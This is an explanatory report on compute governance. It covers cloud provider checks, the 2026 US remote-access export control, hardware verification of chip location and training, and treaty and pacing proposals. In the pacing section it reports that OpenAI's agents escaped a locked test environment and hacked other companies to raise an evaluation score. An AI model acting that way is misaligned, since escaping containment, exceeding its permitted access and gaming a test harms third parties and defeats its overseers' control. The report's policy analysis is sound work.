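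Egan and Heim knew that their scheme would miss some dangerous uses. They noted that less advanced models, which need little compute, already raised concerns about biochemical weapons and cyberattacks. But they thought that monitoring the compute behind every AI model would collect too much information to be useful and would burden the industry, so they left these dangers to other safeguards. That is a reasonable choice for a scheme about frontier training, but it means the scheme offers little protection against the kind of person the 2021 order targeted.

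Banking history suggests that checks on small accounts would also need determined enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Criminals also learned to hide behind shell companies, and an identity check on a shell company reveals little unless the provider finds out who owns it.

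### What a cloud provider can see and do

Heim and colleagues described four roles for cloud companies and judged how feasible each was with 2024 technology. They compared the companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts |
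| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and their use of compute | Highly feasible, and already common |
| Verifier | Checks identities, the type of job and the amount of compute | Likely feasible for large jobs, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not yet for a particular model |

The verifier's role is the most useful addition to the threshold laws. A developer might claim it used its chips to train several small models, each below the legal threshold, rather than one large model above it. The provider could compare this claim with the pattern of use and alert the regulator if the two did not match. As an enforcer, the provider could also refuse to supply compute above the threshold until the developer proved it had notified the government.

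Providers can do this without looking at a customer's code. They know how many chips the customer ordered, how those chips are connected and how long they ran, which is probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its size. They can't tell from this what the training data contained or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous behaviour. A provider therefore could not have known whether the lower threshold for biological sequence data in Biden's order applied to a model unless the customer let it inspect the data. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, might eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

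A harder problem is that some of the largest developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply to in-house computing, so that companies could not avoid them by supplying their own. But those companies would then be reporting on themselves, and the main attraction of using cloud companies as intermediaries was that regulators would not have to rely on developers' own reports.

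### The November 2026 control, step by step

The new control took effect on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires a supplier to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to Chinese companies. Under American export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the data centre. The control does not declare cloud access itself to be an export.

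"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, roughly 760 H100s or 200 of NVIDIA's GB300s. This threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer in most countries purchase each year without a licence.

The limit applies to capacity at any one time, and a customer could stay just below it indefinitely. Running at peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit prevents a quick frontier run at a single site. It would still allow a customer to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which 760 chips could supply in five months.

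A provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two of its buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the Bureau adds together the compute at "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether several Chinese customers at one site count together. The firm calls the threshold and the method for adding up compute key issues that companies should consider commenting on before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

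The next step is to identify the customer's nationality. The control covers companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there, even if they are local subsidiaries elsewhere. The Bureau has applied the same test to purchases of physical chips since November 2023, as the law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, had used a Singapore subsidiary to rent more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips in Norway, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). That contract would be more than two and a half times the limit even if each B200 counted as only one H100, and the B200 is considerably faster.

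But ByteDance might not need a licence for all of those chips. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the models that choose which videos or products to show people, because the Bureau does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption makes the provider's job much harder. Company records show who owns a customer, but telling a recommender system from a language model may require information about the customer's software, which providers usually promise not to inspect.

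The control also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Norway bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which for a cloud company could mean losing its supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster call some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

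Officials will judge each application case by case, so a customer that needs a licence may still get one. BIS says it is mainly concerned about weapons, cyberattacks and other military or intelligence uses, but the trigger for needing a licence has little to do with these. A Chinese company training a medical model on a thousand H100s would be above the limit, while a Chinese weapons laboratory renting a hundred would be far below it, although other export rules on military uses might apply to the laboratory. The trigger makes more sense as a way to limit how much frontier training Chinese companies can do, which BIS also gives as an aim. As with the controls on physical chips, careful safety testing does not exempt a customer.

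The control also appears not to cover remote use of chips located in the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and the Bureau's explanation refers to "foreign data centers". A chip that an American company installs in Texas has not gone abroad, even if the person using it is in Beijing. Wiley observes that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on cloud access but does not entirely overturn it. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, the Bureau could regulate this kind of access directly.

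### Splitting a training run

A threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large deposits into smaller ones. The United States eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to split up their compute use in the same way.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s from each of sixteen unrelated providers, keeping each rental just under the limit of 12 million TPP. Together, the 12,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 98 days at their 16-bit peak. Each provider would see only about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the 10^26 reporting threshold and the EU's threshold of 10^25.

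The developer would still have to make the chips work together. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs required chips in one place. Biden's order reflected the same assumption. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty to report foreign customers' training runs covered only models trained on a cluster in a single data centre, so a run split between cities might not have had to be reported, whatever its size.

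That assumption is now weaker. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups share what they have learned. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on chips spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is not evidence that the method would work as well for a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which separate sites can do without constant communication.

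Regulators could detect a run split across providers by adding up the customer's use at each one. Heim and colleagues recommended standard reports for this purpose. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information with each other, but warned that American antitrust law might restrict sharing between competitors. A government office could collect the reports instead. But to detect a run split sixteen ways, it would need reports on customers using a sixteenth of the amount of compute that worried it. This lower reporting threshold would cover many more ordinary customers, which Egan and Heim had hoped to avoid.

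The November control partly addresses this because its definition of linked data centres includes digital links. The Bureau could argue that sixteen sites working on one model form a unified whole, whoever owns them. But each supplier needs a licence only if it knows that its chips will contribute to such an arrangement, and a provider that rents out 750 chips may not know what the other fifteen are doing.

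### Privacy, cost and foreign clouds

Privacy objections began with the first order. In 2021, Wiley's *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* warned that it could expand the government's ability to monitor and track people who use internet services. Heim and colleagues defended their own scheme on this point by arguing that the customers running frontier-scale jobs are companies, while laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. Providers could also rely on billing records instead of looking at a customer's data. These are good arguments for reports on very large customers, but they do not help much to justify identity checks on every foreign account, since many of those accounts belong to individuals or small organisations with reasons for wanting privacy.

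Egan and Heim cited an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expected a frontier scheme to cost far less, because it would affect few customers and few providers, most of them very large companies such as Microsoft and Google. The November control also affects smaller firms. A cloud company with a few thousand chips must investigate who ultimately owns its customers, and perhaps what they are computing, with fewer lawyers than Microsoft has.

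A criminal group could also rent its eight H100s from a foreign company if only American providers had to check identities. Heim and colleagues therefore thought their scheme's success depended on other governments adopting it. Egan and Heim pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. Cloud computing has no comparable body. The G7 countries founded the task force in 1989, almost two decades after the Bank Secrecy Act.

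The November control applies to foreign clouds through the chips they use. A provider in Norway or Brazil needs American permission because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, and the Bureau can restrict the provider's future supply if it disobeys. The rule therefore needs less cooperation from other governments than a worldwide identity check would, at least while providers have no good alternative to those chips. A Chinese customer can still move to a cloud that uses Huawei's chips, if enough of them are available.

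Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to the cloud because they thought American companies would lose business while China concentrated on its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They also argued that renting out compute gives the United States more control than selling chips. A provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after delivery. They wanted to use customer checks to learn about the risks first, and to restrict large amounts of compute only for companies on the Commerce Department's list of restricted firms.

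The November control covers every company headquartered in China, whether or not it is on the list, though it is not a complete ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to align remote access with the controls on physical shipments. That closes an obvious loophole, but it also gives up some of the advantage that Egan and Heim saw in renting. Officials have reviewed H200 sales to China case by case since January 2026 and now review large rentals to Chinese companies the same way, although they could cut off access only to the rented chips if relations worsened.

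### Effects on Chinese developers and their suppliers

Renting had become an important source of compute for Chinese companies by late 2026. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was looking for NVIDIA chips at European cloud companies in early November, and American law did not then stop those companies from selling it compute. Some providers had also come to depend on Chinese customers. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary supplied 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, a British company that rented it chips in Norway.

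NVIDIA began to restrict this business shortly before the government did. It told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and one complaint was that this would "definitely hurt business", according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nscale would have failed that test on its 2025 figures. After the Bureau released its rule, NVIDIA warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). A supplier's warning may change behaviour faster than a licensing deadline, since losing access to NVIDIA's chips would seriously harm most cloud companies.

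Moonshot was among the first to react, abandoning a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre in the week the Bureau announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The article links the decision to the restrictions on remote access. But the rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, which may have been another obstacle, so a cancelled contract in Norway would be better evidence of the effect of the remote-access control alone.

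Under the control, Moonshot can still rent below the limit, use a provider that obtains a licence, or spread its work across several sites. The 90-day period for existing services runs until February, so it is too early to see the full effect in any company's models.

If losing rented chips does delay Moonshot's next model, the delay will also affect people outside China. Moonshot publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone who downloads them, including the criminal group with eight rented H100s, would have to wait longer for a better one.

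## Verifying where chips are and what they compute

Export licences, reporting duties and cloud customer checks all depend on what companies tell the authorities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent way to confirm how much compute a developer used for training. Hardware verification uses technical means to check where chips are or what they are computing.

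The main proposals range from lists of serial numbers to processors that would sit beside each AI chip and block forbidden work.

| Technique | What it can show | To whom | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips an owner admits to holding, and where | The authority that keeps the list | Needs no new technology |
| Location check | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | Whoever runs the server | In use on some NVIDIA chips |
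| Training record | What data and how much compute produced a model | An inspector | Tested on small models |
| Networking limit | That a buyer cannot easily join chips into a large cluster | The exporting government | Proposal |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | That a chip has followed agreed rules, or will follow them | Any government that trusts the design | Early design work |

### Chip registries

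A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location. These entries may be false, so an inspector has to check a random sample of the chips in person. If a company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them, an inspector who asks to see 44 chosen at random has a 99% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the company sold only 100, the inspector would have to ask for about 450 for the same chance.

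An audit must not leave the company time to bring missing chips back before inspectors arrive. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, makes this point about the American bill that would require checks on exported chips. The bill allows "periodic" audits, which need not be surprise visits.

An owner could also leave chips off the registry. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore propose tracking chips from the factories to registered data centres. Because few factories make advanced chips, an authority could compare the number produced with the number registered. Even a perfect registry would not show what the chips were computing.

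### Location checks by signal delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method using a chip whose owner says it is in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip sends back a reply that confirms its identity cryptographically, using a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. The signal has to go there and back, so:

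maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 150 km. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. It might be in Singapore or Sumatra, but it cannot be in China, because a reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is probably much closer than 600 km.

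A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network can delay an honest owner's reply. The owner of a smuggled chip cannot make the signal arrive sooner, so a delay of 30 milliseconds would justify an inspection, but it would not show that the chip was in China.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes a system with about a dozen servers and a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either figure is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre from its neighbour.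 Ruling out China is harder for chips near its land border. Hanoi is about 140 km from the border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip's reply arrived within about 0.9 milliseconds.

The system would be fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide and that NVIDIA could add the feature through a firmware update because its chips already have the necessary hardware. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and found signal delay the most promising.

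The weakest point is probably the secret key. Someone with physical access to a smuggled chip might extract its key and put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would then respond in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware characteristics, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

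Location checks also cannot identify who is using a chip. The chips that ByteDance rented in Norway would have passed because they were where their owner said they were.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own checks

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to use a check of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. A week before the approval, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In early December the act was still awaiting a vote as part of the annual defence bill. Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", Faisal reported.

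According to Rehman, the committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose on-site audits or inventories instead of signal delay. The department would have a year from enactment to impose a basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks might not start until December 2027 and the stronger ones until the end of 2030. Exporters would also have to report chips whose location they could not confirm, and any signs of tampering.

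NVIDIA has become somewhat more open to location checks. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). By December it had built a location feature that customers could choose to install (Reuters, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, 2025).

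An industry association that includes NVIDIA nevertheless called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

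On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. The tool, which covered more than 100,000 chips, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Voltgrid News reports that the identity check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which leaves out the H100 and H200. This may be a limit of NVIDIA's product more than of the method, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

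Opponents of the bill also object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, replies that timing a signal does not require hidden access, and that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the law should not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, and does not stop NVIDIA from adding one.

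The Chinese government has treated tracking as a threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Catching smugglers in Malaysia does not require Beijing's consent, but Chinese suspicion gives buyers another reason to prefer Huawei. Supporters of the bill expect tracking to increase American chip exports to the rest of the world. The Center for AI Safety argues that if officials could find diverted chips, they could approve more exports instead of restricting whole countries.

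### Records of what a chip has computed

The idea of checking training itself through the chips goes back mainly to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model by DeepMind. Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs without seeing developers' models or data. The scheme has several steps:

1. From time to time, each chip's firmware logs a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them.
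2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector collects the logs from a random sample of chips, and the developer must match every fingerprint to a declared run.
4. The inspector has parts of the run repeated, on computers both sides trust, to check that the transcript really leads to those weights.

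A fingerprint that matches no declared run would be evidence of secret training. A large run uses many chips, so the inspector can catch it by sampling a few. But Shavit's scheme also needs a chip registry, because a developer could otherwise train on chips the inspector did not know about.

For a safety regulator, such records would be a big improvement on self-reporting. They could show that a developer stayed below a compute threshold, left out forbidden data, or tested the same version of the model that it released, but not that the test was any good. Transcripts are also hard to check, partly because repeating a calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes methods that detected all the published ways of faking a transcript, but the experiments used models far smaller than today's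 frontier models.

Cruder monitoring is available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even without disguise, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if AI training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training and the software misclassified 5% of both training and other jobs, it would correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495.

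A more direct method is to meter the operations on the chip. The H100 already counts them, but engineers designed its counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. One proposal would instead scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each block would need at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. By one estimate that the paper cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and chips with it would take another four years to become widespread. If development started at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

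### Limits on chip-to-chip networking

A manufacturer could make large training runs difficult without recording anything. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes a "fixed set" of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the set. A buyer could not easily combine many sets into one large cluster, so the exporting government would not need to monitor the buyer afterwards.

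When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is trained, for example, groups of chips that hold separate copies of the model have to exchange an adjustment for each of its 405 billion parameters after every step. At two bytes per adjustment, that is 810 gigabytes. A link of one gigabyte per second would take 13.5 minutes to carry that data, while the step itself might take five seconds.

But if the groups used a method such as DiLoCo and exchanged results only every 500 steps, the same delay would come after every 42 minutes or so of work and lengthen the run by only a third. DeepSeek trained V3 despite the much milder interconnect limit of 2022. A networking limit would also do little to prevent misuse, since eight well-connected chips are enough to run Llama 3.1 405B.

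### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine checking with enforcement. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. The processor could certify what the chip had done or stop the chip from breaking a rule. For instance, two governments might agree that no training run could exceed a certain size without both their signatures, and the processors would halt any run that exceeded the limit without them. The rules would be updatable, so the governments could change the limit without replacing the hardware.

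In a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Aarne and Petrie discuss at length how rival governments could come to trust the same device. Chinese and American officials have little reason to trust a security processor designed in the other's country. Both could point to suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

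One solution is for the two sides to design the device together and justify every choice. Another is to put two processors in each device, one made by each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie think this would be affordable if the security hardware cost little compared with the AI chip, with doubling it raising the overhead from perhaps 5% to 10%. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trusted, possibly several nested inside one another.

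International inspectors would also watch the factories and take random devices apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one. The chance would be above 99.99% for 10,000 devices but 0.1% for a single device. The system would therefore be much better at preventing secret frontier training, which takes thousands of chips, than at preventing the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

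FlexHEGs are among the least developed of these techniques. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published an answer to how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down, and that a successful attack on the processor could defeat the whole device. It also finds that the mechanisms most useful for checking a treaty are generally the least mature. The time to introduce them may be limited, because doing so is easiest while very few companies make advanced chips.

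### Different users, different purposes

Aarne and Petrie match the uses of flexHEGs to dangers much like those in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories. Keeping chips from dangerous groups would address malicious use, and proof that developers follow safety rules would address loss of control. Assurances about the balance of power would help keep relations between states stable. The same device might be used in each case, but different people would check it for different reasons.

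An American export official uses a location check to deny chips to China, and can do so without offering anything in return. Supporters defend this as a remedy for misuse and as a way to stay ahead. A safety regulator would use training records to check whether a domestic developer had taken the required care, which is the remedy for accidents. Rival states that had agreed to limit their training runs would need to check each other, so that each could hold back without fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Only this last use comes close to a remedy for structural risk.

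The likely attacker also changes from a cloud company to a state. A company that depends on NVIDIA for its next chips has a strong reason not to tamper with the ones it has, while a state has the laboratories, money and time to try. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even against states, the devices don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way.

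In its present form, Fleet Intelligence could not support an agreement between the United States and China. NVIDIA controls the tool and the audits are American, so China would learn nothing about chips in the United States. The data could still help verify a future treaty. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, partly so that inspectors could use the records this way. The committee's text allows the department to do this but does not require it. But China may be hard to persuade that a tool originally aimed at Chinese buyers is neutral.

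### Old chips, secret data centres and privacy

Millions of existing chips lack the more ambitious features, and owners could stockpile them. Aarne and Petrie propose registering and monitoring these stockpiles. The chips should also become less useful for frontier training over time. If the speed of NVIDIA's best chips keeps doubling every 1.3 years, the best chip in six and a half years will be 32 times as fast as today's. But better training methods let developers do more with old chips, so a stockpile too slow for frontier training could still produce a model as dangerous as today's.

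Larger data centres are harder to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would use about 600,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and infrared imaging can detect the heat. But training BLOOM, a large open-weight language model from 2022, used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Measuring power use also cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and nobody has published an error rate for attempts to do so. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden sites, as they do for nuclear programmes. They accept that malicious groups would probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but think the most powerful models are the greater danger to international security.

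Some verification techniques intrude on privacy more than others. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, which its buyer usually has to tell the exporter anyway. Training records are more sensitive because they concern a developer's data and methods. Fingerprints and trusted computers would protect much of this information. Rivals would most want to inspect military and intelligence sites, but governments would hesitate to let foreign inspectors examine chips there even with these protections.

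## Proposals to limit or pace frontier training

Export controls, reporting laws and cloud customer checks still let American developers train models of any size in the United States. Several proposals would restrict that freedom. Some would set a frontier ceiling, an amount of training compute above which a run would be illegal or need special approval. Others would slow AI development in other ways, such as making a company wait before it uses a new model in its own research. In 2026, "pacing" became the usual word for slowing down without stopping.

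### A treaty limit on training compute

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the strictest of these proposals, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that companies are on course to build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to make it safe. The treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

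- Below 10^22 operations, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it must show its code and data to the treaty's technical body in advance, use only approved training methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.

The limit for further training of a finished model, including any model older than the treaty, is lower, at 10^23 operations. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the main limit by a factor of more than three, and Llama 3.1 405B by a factor of almost forty. MIRI's researchers chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

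To make secret runs impractical, the treaty would allow clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Running at peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. But they could perform 10^22 in about a week, so the limit on cluster size protects the ban much better than it protects the approval requirement.

The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even if they used more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways.

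The draft cites arms control as a precedent for numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap existing warships. Neither is a close parallel, because floating-point operations don't measure destructive power directly, as kilotons do.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a compute limit worldwide. As examples, they mention an initial ceiling of 10^25 operations and a cluster limit of 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s), but they do not commit to either. They would combine chips that enforce a cap with registries, customer checks, export controls and production quotas. They compare the system to taxation, in which a tax code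 defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for evasion later.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rejected capability tests as the main trigger because a test can find only the dangers someone has thought to test for. They would instead use tests to adjust the compute ceiling. If a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, an expert panel could lower the ceiling.

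### Prior approval for large runs

A ceiling can also be a threshold above which developers need permission to train. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting at 10^26 operations and raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier models. Developers would at first notify the government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

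An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor these national systems. To encourage countries to join, only those that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Governments could also stop companies that refused oversight from accumulating these chips. The United States and its allies could go further and carry out frontier training themselves, in a joint project with companies.

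Belfield expected that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030. That is 200,000 times MIRI's limit, and Belfield's scheme would allow such a run if regulators judged the risks low enough.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

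A week later, employees of several AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later reached 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development. They did not propose a limit or ask anyone to slow down yet. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the idea was popular but nobody knew what it meant in practice.

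In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on artificial superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as progressives drawing a line in the sand. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by capability. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

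The summary does not specify a compute limit, and it mentions export controls only as one way to extend the ban to other countries. MIRI's researchers would have preferred a capability limit too, but settled on a compute limit because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that a company use no more than 15% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable. They work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under their proposal, a company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, slightly above the proposed cap, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps all its chips and can still earn money from them,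 which should make the rule easier to accept than a ban on large training runs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The government could also block dangerous training or releases. Amodei would base such decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards, not on a compute cap.

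| Proposal | Limit | What it leaves alone | Enforcement | Is compute the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | No training above 10^24 operations, approval above 10^22 | Existing models, small runs, exempted uses | Inspections, export controls, sanctions | Yes, along with limits on research |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A ceiling, for example 10^25 | Smaller runs | Chip features, licences, audits | Yes |
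| Belfield | Approval above 10^26, rising over time | Smaller runs | Loss of access to chips | Yes |
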